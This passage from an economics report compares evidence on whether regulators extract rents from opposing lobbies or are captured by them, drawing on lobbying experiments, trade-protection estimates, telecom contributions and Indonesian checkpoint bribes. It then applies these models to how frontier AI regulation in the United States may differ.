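|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 50 | 1 | 49 |
| 50 | 40 | 10 |

When popularity was uncertain, candidates took more as uncertainty grew and less as the salary rose, as predicted. In Xiamen, greater uncertainty had no such effect. Heggedal and colleagues made uncertainty five times as large instead of doubling it, and their candidates had only one decision to make, so the change was probably easier to understand.

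The theory predicted the amounts of rent less accurately. Without uncertainty, competition should eliminate rents at any salary, but candidates took more when the salary was low. They also didn't always take more in an uncertain election than in a certain one with the same salary. Rents differed most from the theory's predictions when uncertainty was high and the salary low, where the predicted rents are largest. Heggedal and colleagues can account for these differences by combining quantal response equilibrium with risk aversion.

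Evidence from real politicians is more mixed than the laboratory result. Heggedal and colleagues review a study of Italian mayors, whose salaries rise when a town reaches 5,000 inhabitants. Better-paid mayors seemed to run their towns more efficiently, but mainly because the higher salary attracted different people. A salary can't attract better candidates in a laboratory where the researchers assign the roles. A study of Brazilian municipalities estimated that doubling politicians' wages would have only a minor effect on corruption compared with other measures, and a comparison across countries found no significant relationship between government pay and corruption.

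A salary restrains the candidates in this model because they lose it if voters reject them. An appointed regulator's salary doesn't depend on an election, so a raise would restrain the regulator only if someone were likely to detect misconduct and dismiss the regulator for it.

### From students to agencies

In a laboratory, unlike in a study of a real agency, the researcher knows what the official would have done without any payments. In the Xiamen lobbying game, an unpaid agent would have chosen a tax rate of 50 per cent and received 3 points. After allowing for what they lost by choosing other rates, agents averaged 3.53, 3.54 and 3.72 points in the three treatments, so their average net rents were 0.53, 0.54 and 0.72 points.

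The amounts of money were tiny, however. The difference in net rent between the most equal game and the most unequal one was about 2 cents per round. An agent who chose the wrong tax rate lost less than a cent before counting the payments. People may calculate more carefully when a decision could end their career or lose a company billions of dollars, and professional lobbyists have help from colleagues and consultants. But they also choose among far more than three policies, so they may find it harder than the students did to price every option.

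The computer in the Xiamen game also enforced every promise, whereas no court will enforce a real lobby's promise to an official. The lobbying experiments therefore test the bidding model under favourable conditions. When the truthful equilibrium fails even under these conditions, economists have less reason to rely on it elsewhere.

The students acting as agents had no duty to anybody, broke no law by taking the money, and could not be found out by a journalist or inspector. Heggedal and colleagues point to an earlier experiment by Aragones and Palfrey in which political wording did not change how candidates behaved, but that result may not hold for a payment that the instructions called a bribe. Agency staff may also have chosen public service because they care about the policy, so they could be harder to bribe than students.

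In the journal version of their study, Galiani and colleagues recommend sending more inspectors and auditors to places where people's interests conflict most. Their election result gives this some support where the conflict is about income and taxes. The support is much weaker for a dispute between lobbies over safety rules, because it depends on differences in payments that are mostly significant only at the 10 per cent level.

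None of these experiments is about AI policy. A closer experiment would give the lobbies equal incomes and pay them according to how strict a rule the agent chose. In one treatment, both lobbies would want a stricter rule than the agent does. In another, one would want a stricter rule than the agent does and the other a looser one. The Xiamen experiment didn't compare these cases, because its principals either agreed with the agent or pulled it in opposite directions. The bidding model predicts that allied lobbies would change the rule and leave the agent no better off, while opposed lobbies would make the agent richer. With enough sessions, the experiment could measure capture and extraction separately.

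## Evidence from other regulated industries

Researchers can't measure a real official's net rent as directly as they can in a laboratory. They can observe what companies pay, how policy changes, and sometimes whether one side pays more because its rival does, but each of these is only partial evidence of the rent.

### The used-car rule

McChesney's theory of threats predicts that politicians can profit from a rule that never takes effect. In one case from his 1987 article, Congress told the Federal Trade Commission in 1975 to write a rule for used-car dealers. In 1980, Congress gave itself the power to veto the commission's rules without the president's signature, so legislators who offered relief no longer had to share the proceeds with the White House. The commission then adopted a rule that would have made dealers tell buyers about known defects. The dealers lobbied against the rule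 and gave money to members of Congress, which vetoed it in 1982.

This was extraction if Congress ordered the rule so that it could later charge for removing it. But seven years passed between the order and the veto, and many of the legislators who voted in 1982 had not been in office in 1975. It could equally have been capture, with dealers paying for a policy that hurt their customers. The money may not have been decisive. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such vetoes were unconstitutional, but the commission, by then under a chairman chosen by Ronald Reagan, still dropped the duty to disclose defects.

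A threat that nobody carries out is hard to prove. Most bills in Congress die, and industries routinely give money to the legislators who oversee them, so by chance some bills will die soon after a donation. Share prices can provide a little evidence. If investors take a bill seriously, the shares of the companies it would hurt should fall when a legislator introduces it and recover when the legislator drops it. They should recover only partly if the companies had to pay, or if investors expect another attempt.

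But share prices would also fall and recover if the sponsor sincerely wanted the bill to pass and it failed. Better evidence of extraction would be a sponsor who introduced the same bill before every election, raised money from the industry and never asked for a vote. Even that would miss threats made without a bill, since a remark at a hearing may be enough to make an industry pay.

The used-car case doesn't fit the bidding model or the all-pay contest well. Both require rivals who spend money, but the rule's supporters mostly relied on the courts.

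### Bids for import barriers

Economists have tested the bidding model most thoroughly on trade policy, where they can compare many industries under one government. In the Grossman–Helpman model, industries offer contributions in return for tariffs, and the tariff *t* on an industry's product should satisfy

*t*/(1 + *t*) = [(*I* − *α*)/(*a* + *α*)] × (*z*/*e*)

Here *I* is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't, *α* is the share of the population that belongs to a lobby, and *a* is the value the government puts on a dollar of public welfare compared with a dollar of contributions. The ratio of domestic output to imports is *z*, and *e* measures how strongly imports respond to price. An industry with a lobby should get more protection if its output is large compared with imports, because the industry gains more from a higher price and the country loses less. An industry without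 a lobby should get negative protection, such as a subsidy for competing imports.

In *Protection for Sale: An Empirical Investigation*, Goldberg and Maggi (1999) applied this formula to American manufacturing in 1983. They looked at quotas, anti-dumping duties and other non-tariff barriers, because governments negotiate ordinary tariffs with each other while the model describes a government that acts alone. They measured protection by the coverage ratio, roughly the share of an industry's imports that faces such a barrier. It averaged 13 per cent. They used campaign contributions only to decide which industries counted as organised.

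Organised and unorganised industries differed as the model predicts, but the predicted pattern within the organised group was not statistically significant. Goldberg and Maggi also added other variables that might explain protection, such as unemployment and market concentration, and none significantly improved the fit. Because the coverage ratio can't fall below zero, they couldn't tell whether unorganised industries received the negative protection that the formula implies.

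Goldberg and Maggi estimated that public welfare made up a surprisingly large share of the government's objective, about 98 per cent, and contributions about 2 per cent. This makes *a* between about 52 and 70, depending on how they converted coverage ratios into tariffs. Their 1997 draft gave a range of 50 to 88. If *a* were 60, the government would value a dollar that goes to an organised industry at less than 2 per cent more than a dollar that goes to anyone else.

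In *Is Protection for Sale?*, Gawande and Bandyopadhyay (2000) also used American non-tariff barriers, and tested the model's predictions about both protection and lobbying spending. They concluded that economists should take the model seriously. But according to *Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy* (Gawande, Krishna and Olarreaga, 2005), they too found a very high weight on welfare.

Such a weight is hard to believe. If *a* is 60, lobbies would have to pay at least $600 million to compensate the government for a tariff that reduced public welfare by $10 million.

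The estimates could be too high because opposing lobbies may cancel each other out and leave little trace in policy, even though both pay. Gawande and colleagues therefore looked for opposing lobbies. About half of manufacturing output goes to other producers, who want it to be cheap. American steelmakers wanted duties on imported steel, for example, while General Motors, Ford and DaimlerChrysler joined Toyota, Honda and Nissan to oppose them. Gawande and colleagues used data from more than 40 countries between 1988 and 2000 to estimate *a* with and without this opposition:

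| Country | Estimate of *a* without opposition | Estimate of *a* with opposition |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 92 | 43 |
| United States | 54 | 21 |
| Mexico | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Bangladesh | 1.8 | 1.0 |

The fall is partly automatic, as Gawande and colleagues acknowledge, because subtracting what other industries use always lowers the estimate. Both American figures are also too imprecise to rule out, at the 5 per cent level, a government that ignores contributions altogether, a possibility that Goldberg and Maggi had rejected. In a separate, more informative test, industries that sold more of their output to other producers received significantly less protection in most of the countries.

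That result fits the bidding model's prediction about policy, but it also fits Becker's theory, in which opposition limits waste whether or not officials gain from it. Gawande and colleagues inferred the opposition from data on which industries buy from which, because most countries don't publish contributions. They also assumed that every industry had a lobby. They didn't measure what officials received, so the trade estimates can't show that officials collect more when interests clash.

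Some economists doubt that the estimates support the bidding model. Kala Krishna describes a simulation in which organised industries get protection whenever imports surge, without anyone selling it. The resulting estimates still looked just like support for the model. Katayama and Krishna devised a test that doesn't require researchers to decide which industries are organised. When they applied it to Gawande and Bandyopadhyay's own data, they found no evidence for the model.

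### Why companies spend so little

In the 1970s, Tullock pointed out that companies spend very little on politics compared with what policies are worth to them. Over the century to the early 2000s, American campaign contributions did not grow noticeably as a share of the economy, and probably shrank. Only about one in four studies available by then supported the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. When researchers controlled for lasting differences between legislators and between their constituents, contributions had little relationship to votes.

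One explanation is that donors mostly give because they enjoy taking part in politics. Another is that researchers looked at votes and missed other favors. As de Figueiredo and Edwards (2005) point out in *Does Private Money Buy Public Policy?*, legislators can help a donor in less visible ways than by voting. They can give the donor a hearing or put pressure on an agency, and an outsider is less likely to connect an agency's decision with a donation to a legislator.

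Small payments fit the bidding model when a lobby has no opponents and the regulator doesn't mind the policy much. They are harder to explain when strong lobbies oppose each other. This is also true in the basic all-pay contest, unless one side has much less at stake than the other.

Another kind of contest can explain low spending without such a difference. Karam Kang studied energy legislation in the American Congress of 2007 and 2008. She analysed each policy separately, because a single bill often contains many unrelated ones. In her model, companies spend money to change the chance that a policy becomes law, and they don't get the money back if they fail. She found that spending had a very small effect on a policy's chances, yet returned more than 130 per cent on average.

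Suppose a company spends $1 million to raise the chance of a policy worth $500 million to it by half a percentage point. It gains $2.5 million on average, but a researcher who looked only at which policies passed would hardly notice the effect. This supports modeling lobbying as a contest in which money shifts the odds, not one in which the highest spender always wins. It is weak evidence about how much rent officials extract, since much of the money goes to lobbyists rather than officials.

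In a research brief for the Cato Institute, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch (2020) report that companies do not, on average, benefit when a candidate they funded wins. They suggest that companies may keep giving because the returns are hard to measure, or because the managers who decide on donations have different interests from the company. The finding is evidence against a simple trade of money for favours, but it is weaker evidence against extraction, because a company that can pay whoever wins has little reason to prefer one candidate.

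### Two paying sides in local telephony

Local telephone service is a closer test, because both sides of the dispute paid. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 let new companies use the established companies' "local loops", the copper wires that connect customers to a switching office. These wires are expensive to duplicate. State utility commissions set the monthly price for using them. The incumbents wanted a high price, while the entrants, including the long-distance companies AT&T and MCI, wanted a low one.

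The law required prices based on cost, but in January 2003 a loop in the most densely populated areas cost $2.59 a month in Illinois, $7.70 in New York and $12.14 in Texas. Prices also changed quickly within a state. In Little Rock, Arkansas, the price rose from $14.00 in 1998 to $18.75 in 2000, then fell to $11.86 by the end of 2002. De Figueiredo and Edwards thought costs could not plausibly explain such differences, so they looked at campaign money instead.

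The study used more than 53,000 contributions from the industry to candidates for state legislatures, worth over $22 million in total. For each state and two-year election cycle, it compared the entrants' share of the money, which averaged about a third, with the loop price at the end of the cycle. This gave 133 observations between 1997 and 2002.

When the researchers controlled for costs, politics and other conditions, they found no significant relationship between the entrants' share and prices. A relationship appeared only when they also allowed for permanent differences between states, such as how firmly an incumbent had established itself with the state's regulators. In that analysis, the price fell by about 4 per cent, or roughly 55 cents a month, when the entrants' share rose by 10 percentage points.

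Prices may have affected contributions rather than the reverse, but earlier prices didn't predict the later mix of contributions. De Figueiredo and Edwards also calculated that unmeasured influences would have to be more than five times as strong as the measured ones to explain the whole result. They tried to remove any remaining bias by replacing the entrants' exact share of contributions with a rank of low, middle or high. This is less convincing because the rank comes from the same share, so anything that distorts one will probably distort the other. For instance, a commission that became friendlier to competition might cut prices and also attract entrants who then gave more money.

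If the estimate is right, influence was cheap. Suppose that the two sides together gave $150,000 in a typical state and cycle, a third of it from entrants. The entrants could have raised their share by 10 percentage points by giving about $26,500 more. If they saved 55 cents a month on each loop they leased, about 4,000 loops would have recovered this in about a year. But the estimate may also reflect lobbying, which would add to the cost, since de Figueiredo and Edwards suspect that companies that give more also lobby more.

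Several details fit the bidding model. Both sides paid, and the price shifted gradually with each side's share of the money, as it would if the decision-maker weighed competing offers. Money from the current cycle mattered but money from the previous one did not, which looks more like payment for a decision than a long-term effort to build a relationship. An all-pay contest in which the highest spender gets everything fits less well. But a contest in which the price depends on each side's share of the spending would produce the same pattern, so the study's results can't be used to distinguish such a contest from bidding.

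The money went to legislators, although the commissions set the prices. Loop prices tended to be higher under Republican legislatures, while the party of the governor and the majority party on the commission made no significant difference. De Figueiredo and Edwards infer that legislators strongly influence regulators, which would let legislators collect money for an agency's decisions. But lobbies weren't the only influence on prices. Elected commissions set them about $3 higher than appointed ones, possibly because high prices for loops in city centres helped incumbent phone companies keep residential service cheap.

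None of this shows how much the legislators gained from the dispute. If both sides had doubled their contributions, the entrants' share and the predicted price would have stayed the same, but the legislators would have collected twice as much. To measure extraction, a researcher would need to know what made total contributions rise.

The best evidence on that comes from a later study of the same industry. *The Market for Legislative Influence over Regulatory Policy* (de Figueiredo and Edwards, 2016) found that telecommunications companies responded defensively to their rivals' contributions. The companies also considered how much support they already had in the legislature and the commission, and how expensive influence was in each state. If a company gives because its rival has given, the conflict between them can increase what legislators collect.

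Defensive giving is consistent with the bidding model, but also with a contest between well-matched sides. It also doesn't prove that the legislators earned a net rent, because some of the money may have compensated them for decisions they disliked. Some companies were also less able to respond than others. In a 2009 version of the study, de Figueiredo and Edwards reported that bans on corporate contributions put interests without an effective political action committee at a disadvantage.

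### Inequality and corruption across countries

The correlation that Galiani and colleagues report between inequality and corruption across 91 countries covers far more officials than the telephone study, but it explains less about why officials profit. They measured income inequality with the World Bank's Gini index and corruption with the World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index.

Good institutions may explain the link between inequality and corruption, so to show that inequality causes corruption, researchers would need a change in inequality unrelated to how well a country is governed. Gawande and colleagues used trade policy to estimate how much governments value public welfare. Their estimates have a correlation of 0.43 with Transparency International's corruption scores, on which less corrupt countries score higher. This hints that institutions matter, though it is also only a correlation.

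Neither measure matches the theory closely. The Gini index measures income inequality, but people with equal incomes can disagree strongly about a safety rule. Rents can include lawful donations, which don't necessarily make a country look corrupt.

The correlation fits Polo's election model, and it fits the bidding model if richer and poorer groups want different policies. It doesn't necessarily contradict the all-pay contest, where unequal stakes reduce spending, because a country with very unequal incomes can still have two lobbies with equally large stakes in the same rule.

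## How AI regulation differs from the models

The telephone and steel disputes involved mature industries whose products regulators understood fairly well. Frontier AI differs in ways that change the models' predictions. Some differences make it easier for an official to profit from a dispute, while others make it harder or make capture more likely instead. Hardly anyone has tested these effects in AI, so most of the predictions are inferences.

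### A few large developers

Ball (2025) notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that only a few firms build frontier systems. The R Street Institute cites research finding that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with another ten close behind.

In an industry with thousands of companies, each is tempted to let the others pay for lobbying, which can reduce the rent an official collects. In the earlier example of a bill that depends on an official's hidden effort, the official's rent would fall from 8 to about 3.6 if two allied lobbies split the stake that one lobby had held. AI developers are closer to a single large lobby than most industries are, so officials should be able to collect more from them.

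In the bidding model, a lobby pays according to the loss its presence causes the regulator and the other lobbies, so a rich company pays no more than a poor one with the same stake. But the model assumes that every lobby can afford its offer, which is more realistic for a large AI developer than for a small advocacy group.

Money from developers becomes a net rent only if the developers face organised opposition. Developers disagree with one another, and some backed opposing political camps in 2025 and 2026. Where they agree, capture is the more likely result. A handful of companies can also negotiate a common position more easily than thousands can, and a common position would remove the rent that came from their dispute.

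Opposition can also come from outside the industry. Ball expects schools, healthcare companies, banks, lawyers and media companies to lobby any powerful AI regulator, because AI threatens their business. They might ask for a rule requiring a licensed professional to review AI output that competes with the profession's work. Ball sees this as a reason not to give one agency authority over all frontier AI, since every threatened group could use that agency to slow the technology down. Such an agency would also be unusually well placed to extract rents from both AI developers and their opponents.

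### Missing bidders

Many of the people with the most to lose from a bad AI rule have no lobby. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) extends Stigler's argument about the unorganised public to technology laws. The R Street Institute adds entrepreneurs who have not yet entered the market to the groups without a lobby. People who aren't born yet also belong in this group, since they can't vote or pay for influence.

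In a Pew poll cited by the R Street Institute, 57 per cent of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high, and only 25 per cent rated its benefits as high. But worried citizens who belong to no organisation make no offer to the regulator. Voters could still punish the politicians in charge if they care enough about AI for it to affect their vote.

A lobby may also represent only part of its side. In the strictness example, where the regulator wants a rule of 10 and the lobbies want 4 and 16, suppose the strict lobby's donors bear only a quarter of the strict side's losses, and the lobby ignores everyone else's:

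| Share of the strict side's losses that its lobby represents | Rule | Regulator's net rent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0 |
| A quarter | 8 | 10.8 |
| All | 10 | 36 |

When the lobby for strict regulation is weak, the lobby for lenient regulation gets most of the policy change it would get unopposed, and the regulator still earns a modest rent. The outcome looks more like capture when less of the strict side is organised.

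Philanthropists fill some of the gap. They can fund researchers and advocates who speak for people without a lobby, and Ball thinks they have ample interest in paying for AI governance work. But an American charity can't give money to a candidate, so it can't match a developer's campaign contributions.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that capture is the greater worry. It reports interviews with 17 AI policy experts, who were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasised some goals. The experts mentioned the industry's ability to set the agenda in 15 of the interviews and advocacy in 13. But the interviews were about capture, so they give little indication of how much officials might extract.

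The experts fear weak rules, whereas the R Street Institute expects large developers to support strict ones to keep out competitors. Ball doubts they will, because technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades.

### What developers know and regulators don't

In the basic bidding model, everyone knows what each rule would do. But developers usually know far more about their AI systems than the regulator does, and the agencies that could close the gap are short of money and technical staff.

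The main American body that tests frontier models is a centre in the Commerce Department. The government recently renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told a House committee that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, although its sponsor thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million.

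Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British AI Security Institute has more than three times the staff of CAISI, its American counterpart, and almost six times the funding, even counting a loan that raises CAISI's budget to about $15 million. The safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 for some of their most powerful models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but neither the developers nor the rest of the government have to act on its findings.

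The centre has also struggled to keep a director. Chris Fall, who resigned in July 2026, was the third head to leave in about a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight reignites*. The centre still had no permanent leader in November. Ball describes similar problems at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips but has too little money and outdated computer systems.

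Regulators' shortage of technical expertise probably makes capture more likely, because, as Ball argues, regulators find it hard not to defer to companies that understand a complex technology better than they do. The shortage probably also makes one kind of extraction less likely. In Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency profits by offering to hide evidence, but a developer has no reason to pay an agency that can't test its AI model and so has no evidence to hide.

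Hiring more experts would therefore give the agency more findings to sell, unless it also had to publish them. In June 2026, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing in private. By November, officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former government officials quoted in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Some critics fear the government could now alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think closer contact with the president could bring the centre more money. There is no public evidence that anyone has sold a finding, but secrecy makes it easier.

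OpenAI has defended the centre in talks with the administration. A developer that expects good test results has reason to want a public tester, because customers will trust the tester more than the company. The developer may also prefer a familiar civilian agency to security officials who could delay a release.

Rivals can supply some of the information that agencies lack. A company can test a competitor's model once it is on the market, and will gladly publish any serious flaw it finds. But it can't test the model before release, when a regulator most needs the information, and it won't want to reveal a weakness that its own models share. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helps developers share safety information that they might not exchange directly for fear of an antitrust investigation. This should help them fix problems, but a company that learns of a rival's flaw in confidence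 may be unable to reveal it.

Regulators can also get tests from companies that don't build frontier models. In October 2026, the data company Scale published a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. This makes regulators less dependent on the developers' own tests, though they then depend on another private company.

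### A government with several roles

An official in the bidding model sets one policy, whereas the US government regulates AI developers, buys their products, controls their exports and has discussed owning shares in them. Straight Arrow News reports that in 2026 the Pentagon effectively blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to loosen its safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and that the Commerce Department later ordered it to cut off foreign access to its two most advanced models. Both decisions may have been sincere, but they show how much the government can harm a developer without passing a law.

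Officials can threaten a developer with more when the government is both its regulator and its customer. If a testing rule would cost the developer $30 million and losing a contract would cost it $50 million, an official who controls both can demand up to $80 million. The threat to cancel the contract is less credible if the government needs the product, because cancelling would also hurt the government.

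Contracts may suit rent extraction better than safety rules do, because an official can take a contract from one developer and give it to another whose model is about as good. If only one company can do the job, it has most of the bargaining power.

Having more roles also gives regulators more ways to be paid. A developer can cheaply and legally give a government department a discount, and an official can take the credit for it, although much of the benefit goes to taxpayers and isn't a rent.

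Owning shares would change the government's own preferences. Suppose it owned 10 per cent of the lenient company in the strictness example and bore a tenth of that company's losses from regulation. It would then choose a rule of about 9.5 instead of 10, even if nobody lobbied. A larger stake would move the rule further. Shares would make it more costly for the government to threaten the company, but would also give the government a financial interest in weak rules.

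### Several regulators at once

A developer may need approval from several officials who don't coordinate their demands. Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, argue that weak governments that don't control their agencies have very high levels of corruption, partly because each agency ignores how the bribes it demands affect the other agencies.

Suppose developers will release 12 − *P* products if they have to pay officials *P* in total for each one. An official who controls the only permit does best by charging 6. Developers then release six products and the official collects 36. A price of 5 or 7 would bring in 35.

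Now suppose that each product needs permits from two officials who set their prices independently. If one charges 4, the other also does best by charging 4. Each release now costs 8, so developers release only four products and the officials collect 32 between them. They would collect 36 if they both charged 3, but neither wants to be the only one to cut their price. An official who charged 3 while the other charged 4 would sell five permits and collect 15, instead of selling four and collecting 16.

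| Officials whose permit is required | Price charged by each | Total price per release | Products released | Total collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 27 |

More officials therefore collect less in total and do more damage. But if a developer needs a permit from only one official and can choose which, the officials undercut each other until the price is close to zero.

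Olken and Barron (2007), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, tested this theory on Indonesian roads. Their surveyors rode with truck drivers on 304 trips through Aceh and North Sumatra, and saw them make more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station staff. The payments came to about $40 a trip, or 13 per cent of the trip's cost. During the study, the government was withdrawing more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh after a civil war, so drivers met fewer checkpoints there.

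The officers at the checkpoints in North Sumatra began to charge more, although nothing had changed there. For each 10 per cent fall in the number of checkpoints on a trip, the average bribe they took rose by roughly 5 to 8 per cent. It would have risen by 10 per cent if the officers had coordinated their prices perfectly, and not at all if their prices didn't depend on the number of checkpoints. Olken and Barron concluded that the officers set their prices independently of one another, as in the example with two permits.

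Two other findings may be relevant to AI. Checkpoints near the end of a route collected larger bribes than those near the start, probably because a driver who had nearly arrived had more to lose by turning back. An agency that reviews a finished model just before release would have similar leverage, since the developer has already paid to train it. Officers also charged more for newer trucks and valuable cargo. If a regulator knew what each release was worth to its developer, it could set a separate price for each and, in the example, collect up to 72 without stopping any release. Setting separate prices is more practical with a few well-known developers than with thousands of small firms.

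The theory applies to AI only where officials can block something. A developer that sells throughout the United States has to comply with every state's laws, so state rules resemble several compulsory permits. To build a data centre, however, the developer needs only one site, and states compete to attract it. Transformer describes a contest in Washington among the president's advisers and cabinet members for influence over the restrictions on Anthropic's models. An adviser who can only try to persuade the president has no permit to sell, but a developer may still think the adviser's support is worth paying for.

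Federal preemption would replace many permits with one. In the example, going from two officials to one reduces the price of a release from 8 to 6 and raises the total collected from 32 to 36. Developers and federal officials could therefore both gain, at the expense of the states. The example does not show whether the federal rule would protect the public better.

### Leaving the country and losing the race

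McChesney's theory of threats depends on owners who can't easily move their capital. A company that can leave won't pay officials more than leaving would cost. If a rule would cost a developer $100 million and moving elsewhere would cost $40 million, officials can extract at most $40 million by threatening to impose the rule.

Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, examines how governments compete over the rules for AI while companies try to take advantage of the differences. According to a summary in ProMarket, a company facing a country's regulation can comply, evade the rule and see whether the government responds, or withdraw from the market. Google and Meta withdrew from China, and Meta and Apple have delayed or avoided launching some AI models in Europe.

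The limit on the rent a regulator can extract is much lower for a small country or a single American state than for the United States as a whole. A developer that moved its headquarters abroad would still have to follow American rules on what it sells to Americans, and few developers could afford to give up those customers. Its data centres would also be difficult to move.

Fear of foreign competition limits threats in a different way. The Trump administration considered several measures against Chinese models, but officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped them, according to Straight Arrow News. In July 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI then released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models on some tasks. Developers know that an official who thinks a delay would help China will be reluctant to hold up an American release.

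Competition between governments for AI companies reduces extraction, but it may increase capture because it gives governments an incentive to offer lenient rules. According to the ProMarket summary, technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator in this way and so prevented it from enforcing European privacy law.

Fear of China also gives officials a valuable favour to sell. A ban on Chinese models would protect American developers much as Stigler's oil quota protected refiners. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser on AI, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of being a "duopoly" that wanted such restrictions to eliminate open-source competitors. He may be wrong about their motives, but American companies that use cheap Chinese models would lose from a ban. Officials could therefore collect from organised lobbies on both sides.

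### Severe harm

A regulator who believes that a bad AI rule could lead to a catastrophe should be harder to buy. To include this in the strictness example, suppose that a rule of *x* costs the regulator *w*(*x* − *m*)², where *m* is the rule it prefers and *w* measures how much it cares. Until now *w* has been 1. Two opposed lobbies whose ideals are a distance *d* on either side of *m* then pay, in total,

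2*d*²/(1 + *w*)

The rule stays at *m*, so the whole payment is net rent. With *d* = 6, the rent is 36 if *w* is 1 and 12 if *w* is 5. A regulator who cares more (a higher *w*) is less likely to side with either lobby, so each has less reason to pay. Capture is harder for the same reason. An unopposed lenient lobby would move the rule by 1 if *w* were 5, compared with 3 if *w* were 1.

This assumes that the lobbies care no more than before. If the possible harm is severe, a safety group will probably care more too, and developers will fight harder if the rule could stop them from releasing a model at all. If both lobbies' losses also became five times as large, the rent would be 180 instead of 12. If only the regulator and the strict lobby cared five times as much, the rule would move from 10 to about 12.2 and the rent would be about 44. So severe harm clearly reduces the rent only when the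 regulator takes it much more seriously than the lobbies do.

That may be rare, because *w* reflects the official's own concern rather than the harm to society. An official who will leave office in two years has less to fear from a disaster ten years away, or from one that mainly affects other countries. Training in the technology or personal responsibility for a decision might raise *w*.

The potential for severe harm could also make regulators' threats more credible. Few developers would believe that an official wanted to block a harmless product, but a warning about cyberattacks or biological weapons is a plausible reason to hold up a powerful model. An unscrupulous official could give the same warning about a model that wasn't dangerous, and the public would struggle to tell the difference if the test results were secret.

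### Rapid change

The basic models describe a single decision, but AI rules rarely stay settled for long. Ball estimated in 2025 that any expensive AI capability would become about ten times cheaper within a year. He also notes that developers change their models almost weekly, and that several legal thresholds failed to cover the first "reasoning" models because legislators had written them for an earlier training method. Each change gives officials a reason to reopen a rule.

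Officials don't necessarily collect more by reopening a rule. Suppose a rule would cost a developer $16 million every year, and the developer values money in each year at 80 per cent of its value the year before. Stopping the rule for good is worth 16/(1 − 0.8) = $80 million to the developer. If officials instead make the same threat every year, the developer will pay at most $16 million each time, so the payments are also worth at most $80 million in total.

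Rapid change in AI raises the total rent officials can extract if new models bring new profits that they can threaten. It may also make bargains easier to keep, because both sides expect to deal with each other again. But a developer would have little reason to trust a promise about future rules from an official at a testing centre that lost three directors in about a year.

Dickinson argues that American agencies often avoid updating technology rules because the rulemaking process is slow and legally risky, so outdated rules remain in force. Agencies turn instead to guidance documents and informal enforcement. If he is right, formal rules give officials fewer opportunities to repeat a threat than one would expect from the speed of the technology. Informal enforcement may give them more, because an official can change a position without a public process and treat companies differently.

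### Who pays first

In Polo's election model, voters pay the rent in taxes, so candidates who take too much lose votes. When an official extracts something from an AI developer, the loss falls first on the company. It reaches voters later and less visibly, through higher prices, delayed products or worse rules.

In the earlier example with equal incomes, each candidate planned to keep $1,000 per citizen. If developers bore three-quarters of the cost and the median voter a quarter, the candidates could keep $4,000. If the voter bore none of it, the election would not limit the rent, which would depend on what the developers were willing to pay.

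Voters might not notice their share even if it were large. The R Street Institute reports that the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. If rents made prices fall a little more slowly, few customers would notice. Some voters might even reward an official for being tough on companies they distrust, whether or not the public benefited.

Developers can tell voters about an unreasonable demand. But a company that complains in public risks further trouble from the official who made the demand, so it may prefer to comply.

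### Predicted effects

"Inference" in the table marks a prediction that follows from a model or an argument and that no study of AI regulation has tested.

| Feature | Effect on the regulator's rent | Effect on capture | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few large developers | Rises if they disagree or face organised opponents | Rises if they agree | Inference |
| Poorly organised public | Falls | Rises | Inference; the experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed also feared weak rules |
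| Developers know more than regulators | Falls if the agency has no evidence to hide; rises if it holds secret results | Rises | Inference |
| Government has several roles | Rises | Rises if it owns shares | Inference |
| Several regulators | Total falls, but each release costs developers more; close to zero if developers can choose their regulator | Unclear | Olken and Barron's study of trucking; inference for AI |
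| Developers can leave, and governments fear losing a race | Falls, except where officials can sell protection from foreign rivals | Rises | Inference |
| Severe possible harm | Falls if only the regulator cares more; rises if the lobbies care as much more | Falls if the regulator's concern grows faster than the developers' | Inference |
| Rapid change | Rises if new models create new profits to threaten | Unclear | Inference |
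| Developers pay first | Rises | Unclear | Inference |

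## Lobbying and election spending on AI policy

By the end of 2026, two rival networks of political committees had spent more than $100 million on American elections to influence AI policy. OpenAI's president was among the main donors to one, and Anthropic backed the other. In the bidding model, officials gain most when lobbies oppose each other like this. But the committees mostly bought advertisements instead of paying officials. Researchers who study influence on AI policy have looked for regulatory capture, not rent extraction.

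### Studies of capture

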